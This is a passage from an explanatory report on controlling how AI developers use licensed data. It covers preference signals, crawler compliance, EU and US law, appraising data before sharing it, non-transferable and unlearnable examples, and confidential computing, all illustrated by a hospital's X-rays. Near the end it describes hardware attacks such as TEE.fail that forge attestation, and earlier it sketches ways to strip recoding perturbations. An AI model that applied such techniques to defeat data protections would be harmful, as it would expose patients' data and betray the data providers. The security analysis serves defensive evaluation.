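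The current categories address part of that objection. They cover training, AI use and search, but not saving a page in an archive or analysing pages for security research without a generative model. The EFF makes a stronger case against Web Bot Auth, a separate IETF effort. It could let sites identify bots cryptographically and block any that had not paid, whereas a preference signal does not block access to the page.

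The objection still has force for researchers who do use generative models, who must be a large share of researchers by now. Keller and Thomson addressed this in draft 05 by listing priorities that could justify ignoring a preference, including free expression, research, preservation and accessibility. Drafts 07 and 08 omit the list and leave others to decide when to follow a preference.

In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) criticise both technology firms and publishers. Writing for Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, and Creative Commons, which publishes open licences, they say that technology firms sometimes ignore access signals or disguise their crawlers, and that publishers respond with lawsuits and blocking, which leaves less information open. If they are right, obeying access signals might keep more pages public, because publishers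 would have less reason to block everyone.

### Whether crawlers comply

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues tested whether bots obey robots.txt. They ran controlled experiments with different versions of the file and used their university's web server logs to track 130 bots that identified themselves, along with many anonymous ones, over 40 days. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. The logs came from one institution, so the exact rates may not hold for a newspaper or a shop. Even so, robots.txt offers weak protection to sites that want to strictly limit what bots do.

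TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots for access, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests to its customers' sites ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and its customers may attract more scraping than most sites.

Both measurements depend partly on the names that bots report. A crawler that identifies itself as an ordinary browser isn't counted, and another operator's bot that uses the name GPTBot can make OpenAI look worse than it is.

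They also measure only the fetching of pages. As with a dataset's terms, a publisher cannot check how a developer uses a page without evidence from inside the company or statistical tests on the finished model. None of the four companies uses the October signal yet, so nobody can measure compliance with it.

### Legal force in the EU

Preference signals have the most legal weight in the EU. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Rights holders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, and for online content the directive mentions "machine-readable means". After that, a developer needs permission or another exception to mine the work.

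The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. Many of the largest developers have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, which, as Cooper explains, commits them to follow machine-readable preferences. The IETF started AIPREF partly because of work on that code.

An opt-out has limits even there. Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research even if the rights holder has opted out. This addresses some of the EFF's concern, but doesn't help most journalists. The hospital group could reserve its rights in the written commentaries, but not in the X-rays themselves if copyright does not protect them.

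In the EU, Article 4 permits text and data mining unless the rights holder has objected, so an "unknown" preference probably leaves a developer free to go ahead. A stray pair of quotation marks in a refusal could therefore have nearly the same effect as permission. Text and data mining is also broader than the IETF's training category. A publisher who wants to stop developers from mining its work for classifiers as well as chatbots should write a wider reservation than `train-ai=n`.

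A German case shows why the format matters. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had copied one of his pictures in 2021 while building a dataset of images and captions. The website hosting the picture had terms of use, written in ordinary prose, that banned automated downloads. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled for LAION, partly because it did not accept that this wording was machine-readable with the technology of 2021. Today's language models can read such wording easily, so a court might decide differently about a recent copy. A publisher is still safer with a standard format, especially one that the developer has publicly promised to honour.

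GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over lyrics that its models could reproduce. In November 2025, a Munich court held that lyrics memorised in a model were copies and that the mining exception did not cover them. If higher courts agree, a rights holder could win such a case without having opted out.

### Legal force in the United States

American copyright law has no equivalent of Article 4. Developers rely on fair use, an exception that courts apply case by case, and a publisher cannot override it by posting a refusal.

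The publisher Ziff Davis made a different claim against OpenAI. It argued that by ignoring robots.txt, OpenAI had broken the US law against circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed that claim because robots.txt is a request to crawlers and does not control access. The same reasoning would apply to the IETF's signals, which the IETF's own drafts describe as preferences and not as a security mechanism. An American publisher that wants an enforceable limit on the purposes its pages are used for will probably have to put them behind a login and make users accept a contract.

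## Testing whether data suits a model before releasing it

The company has to try the X-rays to find out whether they will improve the triage model, because neither a contract nor a machine-readable policy can show this. But if the hospital group hands the X-rays over for a trial, it loses control of them before it has a deal.

*Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) illustrates what it calls a Catch-22 with a researcher who wants other companies' emails to train a phishing detector. The companies will not share their emails without an agreement, but she cannot tell what the emails are worth until she has trained on them. She can either pay for data of unknown value or let her project stall.

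### Arrow's information paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a buyer does not know what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. A buyer who cannot inspect the information first may offer the average value of similar information in the past. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that sellers of the best information then get less than it is worth and leave the market, which lowers the average until eventually only worthless information is left. A hospital that labels its X-rays carefully would be among the first sellers to leave.

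Arrow also noted that there is no paradox if the seller keeps property rights in the use of the information. Purpose limitation is an attempt to give the seller roughly those rights. If the hospital group could be sure that the company would use a trial copy only for the trial, it would lose very little by handing the copy over. But Arrow doubted that legal rights could ever give full protection, because anyone who uses information productively reveals at least part of it.

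A company can test whether training data helps its model without any of its staff seeing the data. A person who has read about an invention cannot forget it on request, but a computer can test a set of X-rays, report a number and erase the rest. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) applies the same idea to text, with AI agents that get temporary access to a seller's information and judge it before the buyer pays.

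### What the AI Act requires

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* will soon require developers of high-risk systems in the EU to assess the "availability, quantity and suitability" of the datasets they need. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and as free of errors and as complete as possible. The data must also reflect the setting where people will use the system. If the company plans to sell its triage model to small rural hospitals, X-rays from a large city hospital may not be enough.

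Several datasets can meet these standards together, so the hospital group's X-rays don't have to represent every patient. The company may want them because they fill a gap in the data it already has.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The Act makes the assessment compulsory, but Article 10 does not require developers to finish it before they receive the data. The company could take all 200,000 X-rays, find them unsuitable and still comply, so a data provider that wants the test done first has to insist on it.

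### Whether a test needs permission

The GDPR applies to testing with personal data. In April 2018 the Hungarian internet company Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database after a server failed. It forgot to delete the copy. Nearly 18 months later, a hacker told Digi that he had gained access to data on about 322,000 people, and sent a line from the test database as proof. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000.

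In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU held that copying data into a test database is further processing, whatever the copy is for. The tests looked compatible with the original purpose, because errors in the original database could have disrupted the service customers had signed up for. But Digi had to erase the copy once the tests were over, and the Court considered it irrelevant that Digi had kept it by mistake.

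The hospital group's position is weaker than Digi's because it would be testing another company's model on health data, whereas Digi was repairing its own system and the CJEU had seen no sign that Digi's data was sensitive. However, the hospital group's notice told patients that it would use their X-rays to build a pneumonia tool, so testing a candidate for that tool arguably falls within the original purpose. The notice would not support a trial of the fracture model. The law firm Bird & Bird suggests in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* that meeting even one of the compatibility criteria may be enough. That seems optimistic for health data, since the CJEU told national courts to consider all the circumstances.

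A contract should therefore cover the trial separately. The hospital group might write:

> The Company may run version 2.1 of the Triage Model once on the 2,000 Test Images, on the Hospital Group's servers, only to decide whether to license the Images. The run must not change the model's parameters. The Company will receive only the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, counted separately for images with and without pneumonia. Within seven days the Hospital Group will delete the model and everything the run produced. It may not use the model for anything else.

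The words "version 2.1" and "once" matter because a company that could test fifty versions would learn which changes suited these X-rays, and could tune its model to them without formally training on them. The last two sentences protect the company, which is also handing over something valuable.

This permission only lets the company measure how well the existing model works on the hospital group's patients. If the model already gets 97% right, the X-rays can't improve it much. If it gets 80% right, they may contain something the model needs to learn, or their labels may be wrong. Measuring the gain from training requires training a model on the X-rays. The hospital group could allow the company to fine-tune a copy of the model on its servers, provided that the company destroys the copy after the test.

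### Documentation, samples and trial runs

The parties can choose between four broad methods.

| Method | What the receiver learns | What the provider learns | Cost and main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | What the data contains, according to the provider | What kind of data the receiver wants | Cheap, but the description may be wrong |
| Small real or synthetic sample | Formats, labels and a rough idea of quality | Very little | Cheap, but a real sample leaves the provider's control and a synthetic one may mislead |
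| Trial run on the provider's servers | The agreed results | The model, unless something shields it | Staff time and computers, and the receiver must trust the provider with its model |
| Secure computation | A score, or only a yes or no | The score, and sometimes part of the model | Minutes to hours of computing and very heavy data traffic, even for small models |

The company can rule out bad matches from documentation alone. If the X-rays come from children and its model is for adults, it can reject them without seeing one. Even Xu and colleagues, whose method encrypts the data itself, assume that both sides already know the number of records, the size of each record and the number of label classes.

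The provider may choose its best images for a sample. The company can prevent this by choosing at random from a numbered list. Small samples also give imprecise estimates of performance. If a model gets 88% of 50 X-rays right, the 95% confidence interval is about 9 points either way. Synthetic X-rays are useful for checking that the company's software can open the files, but the model's accuracy on them depends on the program that generated them as well as on the patients.

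### The trial on 2,000 X-rays

In the invented example, the hospital group sets aside 2,000 X-rays, and the company sends its model to the hospital group's servers. The model gets 88% right. The 95% interval is

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 2,000) ≈ 0.014,

or 1.4 points either way, so the model's accuracy on similar patients is probably between 86.6% and 89.4%.

Now suppose the company fine-tunes a copy on 20,000 of the other X-rays, still on the hospital group's servers, and the copy gets 89% right. If each version were tested on a different set of 2,000 X-rays, the gain would need to be about 2 points to stand out from chance. Testing both on the same X-rays can detect a smaller gain, because only the X-rays on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 100 X-rays, and the new version is right on 60 and the old version on 40, the gain is 20 X-rays, or 1 point, which is just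 detectable. If they disagree on 200, the gain has to reach about 1.4 points.

Those are the smallest gains that would stand out if they appeared in the results. A real improvement would have to be about 1.4 points with 100 disagreements, or 2 points with 200, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trial would probably miss a gain of half a point, which could still matter to a company selling to hundreds of hospitals. The hospital group also has to release the number of disagreements, because it can't be calculated from the two accuracy figures alone.

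Overall accuracy can mislead too. If only 200 of the 2,000 X-rays show pneumonia, a model that never reports pneumonia is still right 90% of the time. The clause therefore calls for separate counts. But at 88% accuracy, the interval for those 200 X-rays is about 4.5 points either way, so the trial is least precise for patients with pneumonia, where accuracy matters most.

The company also has reasons to distrust a trial it does not control. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SecDVA* that a seller who runs the test may inflate the result to encourage a purchase. The hospital group could do this by adding some of the test X-rays to the training set. It could also copy the model. Protected hardware can reduce both risks. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) compare such hardware to an "ironclad NDA" in *NDAI Agreements*.

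### Appraisal by secure computation

Secure multi-party computation lets two parties calculate a result from their private inputs without showing those inputs to each other. Each party splits its numbers into random-looking shares. To hide the number 7, for example, the hospital group's software might keep 52 and send the company 55. Adding the shares and subtracting 100 gives 7, but neither share reveals the 7 on its own. The parties can add hidden numbers by each adding the shares they hold. To multiply hidden numbers, they have to exchange messages, and running a neural network takes an enormous number of multiplications.

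Training in this way would be very slow, so Xu and colleagues estimate the benefit of new data without training on it. They use gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's errors. If *g*<sub>new</sub> is the gradient on the candidate data, *g*<sub>test</sub> the gradient on the company's test data and *H* a matrix describing how the errors curve around the current parameters, the estimated fall in test error is proportional to

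*g*<sub>test</sub>ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*<sub>new</sub>.

The estimate is high when learning from the new data would move the parameters in a direction that also reduces test errors. The company can calculate everything except *g*<sub>new</sub> on its own, without encryption, which saves most of the work.

A test on breast cancer records used 100 candidate datasets of varying quality and compared the method's ranking with the ranking from training on each dataset. The correlation was 0.88 with clean data and 0.81 with a third of the features missing. In another test, the candidate datasets were additional images for a model trained on ten times as many planes as cars. The correlation was 0.92 across all the candidates, but only 0.25 among those with at least 55% cars. The method could separate good datasets from bad ones but was much less reliable at choosing between datasets that were mostly cars.

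Fine-tuning under encryption sometimes gave a perfect ranking, but with a badly chosen learning rate its correlation fell as low as 0.58, and nobody could watch the training to correct it. The estimate reached a correlation of 0.96 and has no such settings to choose. All of these experiments used logistic regression, which is much simpler than the model the company would use for X-rays, and assumed that both parties followed the procedure honestly.

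*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes the possibility of cheating into account. The data owner picks 50 images to represent a set of 1,000. The model owner then challenges the data owner on randomly chosen images, and the data owner must prove, without revealing them, that each closely resembles one of the 50. The data's score combines how varied the images are, how uncertain the model is about them and how many mistakes it makes. The whole process took between 13 and 56 minutes on three small models, while the paper puts an older method at about 16 hours for 2,000 small images. However, PrivaDE generated roughly 380 to 1,600 gigabytes of traffic, and it reveals the middle part of the model to the data owner.

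That score has a weakness when used on medical data. It counts mistakes as a sign that the model has something to learn, but wrong labels can also make a model appear mistaken. Xu and colleagues found this problem with a simpler measure based on the size of the gradient, which ranked datasets with noisy labels in exactly the wrong order. Wong and colleagues give mistakes a fairly low weight, but their experiments mainly varied the mix and repetition of images, so a hospital with careless labels might still score better than it should.

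SecDVA, from November 2026, handles transformers, the type of model behind most current AI systems. It uses a mathematical shortcut to approximate the effect of training and keeps both the data and the model hidden. In unencrypted tests, its scores correlated with the reference values at between 0.82 and 0.98. However, each correlation covered only five or six datasets, and the reference values measured how well one task transfers to another, so the correlations do not directly show how much accuracy a buyer would gain. On a small vision model, the encrypted version took nearly two and a half hours (about 8,572 seconds) and used 6,674 gigabytes of traffic over a very fast local network. On a connection of one gigabit per second, the traffic alone would take about 15 hours.

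SecDVA also makes the seller commit to its dataset cryptographically before the test, so the seller cannot later deliver different data. Checking the commitment for a 32-megabyte dataset took about two milliseconds, compared with 119 seconds for an earlier secure method. A commitment would also be useful in an ordinary trial, because it proves that the X-rays delivered are the ones that were tested, though not that their labels are right.

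Other designs bring in a third party. In *ZK-Value* (2026), a marketplace operator calculates the scores and publishes a proof that it calculated them correctly. On 12 datasets, its results stayed within 0.033 of an exact method's, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For data used at inference, *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (Yao, Barahimi and Ravi, 2026) proposes that agents rank documents without reading them, and that the provider gets paid only when it delivers valid information.

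Even a single score reveals some information, and Xu and colleagues warn that a determined party could in theory reconstruct the data or the model from many scores. They suggest reporting only whether the score passes a threshold. The hospital group should limit the number of tests whichever method it uses. For a single X-ray model, a trial on the hospital group's own servers seems the better choice for now, because it measures accuracy directly and costs much less. Secure computation makes more sense when the model is small and neither side will let the other hold its data or model.

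### Naming a model does not name a task

All of these tests need a task as well as a model. Wang, Yang and colleagues define the value of a dataset *D* as

*V*(*D*, *T*, *f*) = *U*(*T*, *f*<sub>*D*</sub>) − *U*(*T*, *f*).

Here *f* is the model, *f*<sub>*D*</sub> is the same model after it has used the data, *T* is a test set for the task, and *U* is a score such as accuracy. If the parties change *T*, the value can change even though the data and the model stay the same.

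For the triage model this makes little difference, because it has only one task. But suppose the company wants the X-rays for a general-purpose medical model that can also draft radiology reports and answer patients' questions. The 2,000 X-rays might show that it has become 2 points better at spotting pneumonia, but not whether its reports had improved or worsened. The parties could test several tasks and average the results, but the answer would depend on how they weighted the tasks, and the model would still have uses they had not tested.

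An appraisal method can work for one task and fail for another. In SecDVA's experiments, a rival method called FreeShap scored the same image collections for the same model against two targets. Its scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the reference values when the target was a set of artistic images, but −0.90 when the target was a set of sketches. A buyer who relied on FreeShap for the sketches would have tended to choose the worst data.

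The hospital group's permission has the same gap as the test if it names only the model or only the task. Permission for the general-purpose model allows every task it can do, including ones that would harm patients, while permission for pneumonia triage allows any model that does triage, including one that also does many other things. Article 10 does not solve this, because it requires data to be assessed against an intended purpose, which a general-purpose model may not have.

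Naming both is better, but a general-purpose model trained on the X-rays may use what it learned in all its tasks. The hospital group could instead require the company to fine-tune a separate copy, use it only for pneumonia triage and never merge it back into the original. The parties could then test that copy on the 2,000 X-rays.

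## Making data usable only by the agreed model

Copies of the hospital group's live X-rays could reach a subcontractor, a thief or another team at the company, who could run other models on them. The hospital group has two main ways to tie the X-rays to the triage model. It can alter the images so that other models cannot interpret them, or it can encrypt the images and release the key only to a computer that proves it is running the triage model.

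### Directions that the first layer ignores

Wang and colleagues developed the first approach in *Catch-Only-One* (revised 2026). They call the altered inputs non-transferable examples. The method works because a neural network discards part of its input at the first step.

An image reaches the network as a long list of numbers, *x*. The first layer multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results, once for each of its outputs. In matrix notation this gives *Wx*, where each row of *W* holds the weights for one output. If someone adds a change δ to the image, the layer computes

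*W*(*x* + δ) = *Wx* + *W*δ.

If *W*δ is zero, the rest of the network receives the same numbers as before and cannot react to the change.

Many such changes have no effect on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Its first layer reads the image in patches of 7 by 7 pixels with three colours, or 147 numbers, and uses a matrix to turn each patch into 64 numbers. At least 83 (147 minus 64) independent directions therefore have no effect on the matrix's output. A direction is a pattern of changes to the patch's numbers, such as raising the first by two while lowering the fifth by one.

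Many other directions have only a slight effect. The singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, finds all the directions and ranks them. It splits the matrix into three parts:

*W* = *USV*ᵀ.

The columns of *V* are directions in the input, at right angles to each other. For each direction, *S* contains a singular value that measures how strongly the layer responds to changes along it, and *U* contains the matching direction in the output. If a direction has a singular value of 0.001, a change of length 1 along it moves the output by 0.001. Wang and colleagues choose a threshold, τ, and call a direction insensitive if its singular value is at or below τ.

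The data owner then recodes the images as follows:

1. Decompose the first layer of the authorised model once, and keep its *k* insensitive directions as a matrix *V*<sub>s</sub>.
2. For each image, draw *k* random numbers, *z*, and combine the directions in those amounts: δ = *V*<sub>s</sub>*z*.
3. Add δ to the image and release the result, *x̃* = *x* + δ.

The random pattern added to the picture barely affects the authorised model. Another model has different weights, so it responds strongly to some of the pattern's directions, and this overwhelms its response to the picture.

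### A toy case

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, (3, 1), and each model's first layer has one output. The authorised model has weights (1, 0), so it ignores the second number. Another model has weights (0.8, 0.6). The hospital group adds (0, 10) to the image and releases (3, 11).

| Input | Authorised model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: (3, 1) | 3 | 2.4 + 0.6 = 3 |
| Recoded: (3, 11) | 3 | 2.4 + 6.6 = 9 |
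| Second number removed: (3, 0) | 3 | 2.4 |

In the last row, an attacker who has worked out that the hospital group changed only the second number sets that number to zero. The other model's output is then 2.4, much closer to the correct 3 than the earlier 9. It doesn't reach 3 because setting the second number to zero also removes the original 1. The attacker needs to know the direction of the perturbation but not its size.

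### What the mathematics guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove two bounds. The first limits the disturbance to the authorised model. If the random numbers have standard deviation σ, then for any positive number *t*,

‖*Wx̃* − *Wx*‖ < τ√(*k*σ² + *t*),

with probability at least 1 − 2*k*σ⁴/*t*². The double bars stand for length. A larger *t* makes the bound looser but more certain. With 100 directions, σ = 1, τ = 0.001 and *t* = 100, the first layer's output moves by less than about 0.014 with at least 98% probability, even though the perturbation itself has a length of about 10.

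The second bound compares the authorised model with another one, whose first layer is *W*′:

‖*W*′*x̃* − *W*′*x*‖ − ‖*Wx̃* − *Wx*‖ ≥ *c*α*s*′<sub>min</sub>σ − τ√(*k*σ² + *t*),

with probability at least 1 − 2*k*σ⁴/*t*² − *c*√(2/π). Here α measures how far the two models disagree about which directions matter, from 0 (no disagreement) to 1, and *s*′<sub>min</sub> is the smallest singular value among the other model's sensitive directions. Choosing a larger *c* strengthens the bound but makes it less certain. In the toy case, α is 0.6 and the singular value is 1, so a perturbation of length 10 moves the other model's output by 0.6 × 1 × 10 = 6.

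This second guarantee is weak. With the same numbers as before (α = 0.9, *s*′<sub>min</sub> = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1), it gives a minimum gap of only about 0.03, with 90% probability. The proof uses only the direction on which the models disagree most, so the real gap should usually be much larger.

A more serious problem is that the bound applies to numbers inside the network, while the hospital group cares about wrong answers. Wang and colleagues can link the two for the authorised model, because a small disturbance cannot change its preferred answer if that answer leads the runner-up by a wide enough margin. For other models, they have to assume that the later layers do not shrink the disturbance too much, which the hospital group cannot check for a model it has never seen. The evidence that other models fail therefore comes mostly from experiments.

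### How well it works

The main experiment used ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, so random guessing gives 0.1% accuracy. Wang and colleagues authorised each of five models in turn and ran the other four on the same recoded images.

| Authorised model | Its accuracy on clean images | Its accuracy on recoded images | Other models on recoded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 80.2% | 0.0–0.1% |
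| ViT-B | 81.6% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 79.9% | 79.3% | 0.0–1.0% |
| MambaVision-T | 82.4% | 81.0% | 0.0–5.8% |
| SwinV2-T | 80.9% | 71.7% | 4.3–12.9% |

The method works almost perfectly for ResNet-50 but badly for SwinV2. SwinV2 loses about nine points of accuracy, and the other models keep some of theirs. Wang and colleagues think better settings would help. A hospital group that had just run a trial to detect a gain of one or two points would need to retest the triage model on recoded X-rays. None of the published experiments used medical images.

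The method also worked on models that answer questions about pictures. On MMBench, a test of this ability, the authorised model InternVL3 scored 72.6% on recoded images and 72.7% on clean ones, while Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 78.8% on clean images to 18.3% on recoded ones. In one example, GPT-5 described a recoded street scene as coloured static, and Grok 4 described it as an optical illusion.

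Results for text were less clear. The authorised language models stayed within two points of their normal scores, but an unauthorised one, RoBERTa, still scored 63.5 on a sentence-similarity task, down from 87.5 on clean text. The recoding also happens after the software has turned words into numbers, so the provider would have to send numbers instead of a readable document, and the receiver's system would have to accept them.

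Recoding takes about 0.11 milliseconds per image, but compressing recoded images afterwards can make the authorised model less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, ordinary JPEG compression cut the authorised ViT-B's accuracy on recoded images to 68.4%, compared with 98.8% on clean ones. People cannot read strongly recoded images, so the hospital group would have to keep clean X-rays for its radiologists.

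### Attempts to undo the recoding

Wang and colleagues trained a network to restore the recoded images. The same network improved a standard measure of picture quality by 18 to 20 decibels on images with ordinary random noise, but by at most 0.7 decibels on recoded images.

Attackers could also retrain their own models on recoded images, with correct labels and as many examples as they wanted. All five attacking models stayed between 10.3% and 11.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Neither ten times as much training nor a larger model helped.

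These attackers had to find the insensitive directions by trial and error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who estimates the directions can remove much of the perturbation, as in the toy case, without access to the authorised model. An attacker could also train a model to ignore those directions.

Estimating these directions may not be very hard. A strong random pattern that always stays within the same directions should stand out statistically once someone has collected enough recoded images. For ViT-B, DeiT-B and SwinV2, the method adds an identical pattern to every patch of an image. Subtracting the average patch from each patch should cancel that pattern and leave the picture without its average patch. The published attacks do not include this subtraction, although the retraining tests used images recoded for ViT-B, where it should work. The failure of retraining is therefore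 weaker evidence of security than it seems. Wang and colleagues suggest varying the directions and strength of the perturbation between releases, which would make estimation harder.

### What the method requires of both parties

To recode its X-rays, the hospital group needs at least the first layer of the triage model. In ResNet-50, one filter matrix of 64 by 147 weights is enough, so the company could disclose those 9,408 weights and keep the rest secret. Wang and colleagues cite existing rules to defend this kind of access. Under the AI Act, for example, an official assessment body can examine a high-risk model if other evidence is insufficient, and the GDPR entitles people to information about the logic of automated decisions. Neither rule gives a data provider a right to the weights, so the hospital group would have to negotiate for them.

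The bigger difficulty is that the company also has the weights. Wang and colleagues treat the operator of the authorised model as an ally and assume that attackers have only the recoded images. In the X-ray example, however, the company is the most likely to build a fracture model. It could run each recoded X-ray through the first layer of the triage model, get almost the same numbers as from the clean X-ray, and train a fracture model on them. Non-transferable examples can therefore protect the live X-rays from outsiders but not from the company.

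These methods also suit only finished models. Training normally changes the first layer, and the insensitive directions change with it, so the hospital group could prepare the 200,000 training images this way only if the company froze that layer first. The group would have to recompute the directions after any update that altered the layer. If it had several receivers, it would normally make a separate version of each X-ray for each receiver.

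If someone sends a recoded image to the wrong model, that model returns an answer instead of an error message. After a software update, a hospital might send recoded X-rays to an incompatible version of the triage model, and that version could place a pneumonia patient at the bottom of the queue without warning. Wang and colleagues recommend access controls and attestation to prevent this.

### Data that resists training

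For the 200,000 training images, the hospital group could consider unlearnable data. The owner changes each image slightly so that models trained on the images in the usual way perform badly on new ones. For instance, the changes may give all the pneumonia images one faint pattern and the healthy ones another. A network can then sort the training images by pattern and learn very little about lungs.

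*Ungeneralizable Examples* (2024) describes a way to let one authorised network learn from a set of images while hindering others. The data owner trains a generator that adds noise to the images, using the authorised network as a guide. The generator's objective is to keep that network's training errors on the altered images close to its errors on clean ones, while making the altered images hard for other networks to learn from.

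This fits the training stage better than non-transferable examples do, but it depends on the attacker training a model roughly as the owner expected. It also does not protect against models that others have already trained. An insurer with its own lung-disease model could run it on the altered X-rays.

The earlier *Non-Transferable Learning* (2021) instead restricts the model to certain data. In one version, the model works well only on images that carry an authorised patch, and its best accuracy on unauthorised images was 42.7%. The company could use this to discourage customers from running the triage model on other kinds of scan. The hospital group could not impose it alone, because the company controls the training.

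### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply numbers while they stay encrypted. The hospital group would encrypt a live X-ray with its own key, and the company would run the triage model on the encrypted file without seeing its contents. The result would also be encrypted, and only the hospital group could decrypt it. If the company used the same file to train a fracture model, the new parameters would be encrypted too, so the company could not use them.

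Running inference under homomorphic encryption protects the X-rays from the company as well as from outsiders, but it is extremely slow. Common homomorphic schemes also have to approximate the steps in a neural network that are neither addition nor multiplication, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. When Wang and colleagues tried it on models of the size they were testing, a single image took more than 30 minutes. At that speed, 100 X-rays would take over two days. They instead used published results for a much smaller network, which reached 87.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

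According to *OTRO* (2026), a study of confidential language models, homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation are too slow for interactive services, and protected hardware is the most practical option today.

### Releasing a key to an attested model

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer. The processor encrypts the area's memory and blocks other software from reading it, including software that belongs to the computer's operator. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of exactly which software is running inside. Together they let the hospital group give the triage model a key that the company's staff never see:

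1. The hospital group encrypts the X-rays and stores the key with a key service.
2. It writes a release policy that lists the approved hardware, a minimum firmware version and the approved software's fingerprint, a short code computed from the software's contents.
3. The company starts the software in a protected environment, and the processor computes its fingerprint.
4. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key that the chip maker has certified. If the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the GPU produces a report too.
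5. The key service checks the reports against the policy.
6. If everything matches, it sends the key in a form that only this environment can open.
7. The software decrypts the X-rays inside the environment, runs the model and sends out the results.

If an engineer changes the software to save X-rays for training, its fingerprint changes and the key service withholds the key. The approved software must also check the fingerprint of the model's weights, which are usually stored in a separate file. Otherwise the company could swap the model without changing the software.

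The arrangement would not work if the policy were badly written. The example policy in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* checks only that the environment is a particular type of AMD virtual machine and that it complies with Azure's requirements. A fracture model running on the same type of machine would pass both checks. Microsoft offers this policy as an illustration, so a provider who copied it would still have to add checks on the software.

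Even a precise policy relies on somebody reading the code. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If the approved software contained a feature for exporting X-rays, the key service would still send it the key.

The hospital group could use the same steps for the training images by approving a training program instead of a finished model. The program would decrypt the 200,000 images, train the triage model and release only the model's parameters. Once those parameters left the protected environment, the hospital group would again have to rely on its contract.

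### The cost of protected hardware

Protected hardware slows a model by about 1% to 40%, depending on the equipment and how well engineers configure it. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two language models on one Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022. The delay before the first word of an answer rose by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger. Throughput fell by about 15% and 17% from normal speed. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed. It recommends reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point.

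Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found much smaller slowdowns on Nvidia's newer B200. Well-configured systems lost 1–3% of their inference speed, while standard software lost 30–40%. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10–13%. They did not measure how long attestation or start-up takes. Both work for Confidential.ai, which appears to sell this kind of protection.

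The GPU calculates as fast as before, but encrypting its communication with the rest of the system, including every instruction it receives, adds a delay. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer. A simulated language model that sent 181 instructions at every step ran 2.4 times slower, but when the software bundled them into one, the slowdown was only 4%. The slowdown is therefore largely a software problem, at least on one GPU. A hospital that sorts a few hundred X-rays a day would hardly notice it.

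### Attacks on the hardware, 2025–2026

The security of protected hardware is a bigger concern than its speed. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the *TEE.fail* device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

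The attack exploits a shortcut in how these processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. By watching for repeated patterns, Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated fully up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for software that was not running in a protected environment. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from someone else's GPU.

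If the company ran the model on its own servers, it could use this attack to forge a report, receive the key and decrypt all of the hospital group's X-rays. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope, and Intel says it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says manufacturers gave up resistance to physical attacks to keep overheads low.

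The hospital group can reduce the risk by insisting that the model run in a large cloud provider's data centre, where the company's staff cannot touch the machines. But ordinary attestation does not identify who runs a machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for each of its processors, identifying each one by the unique number built into the chip. The key service would release a key only if the chip in the attestation report had such a certificate. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. The scheme works only if the cloud provider guards its machines properly and does not attack them itself.

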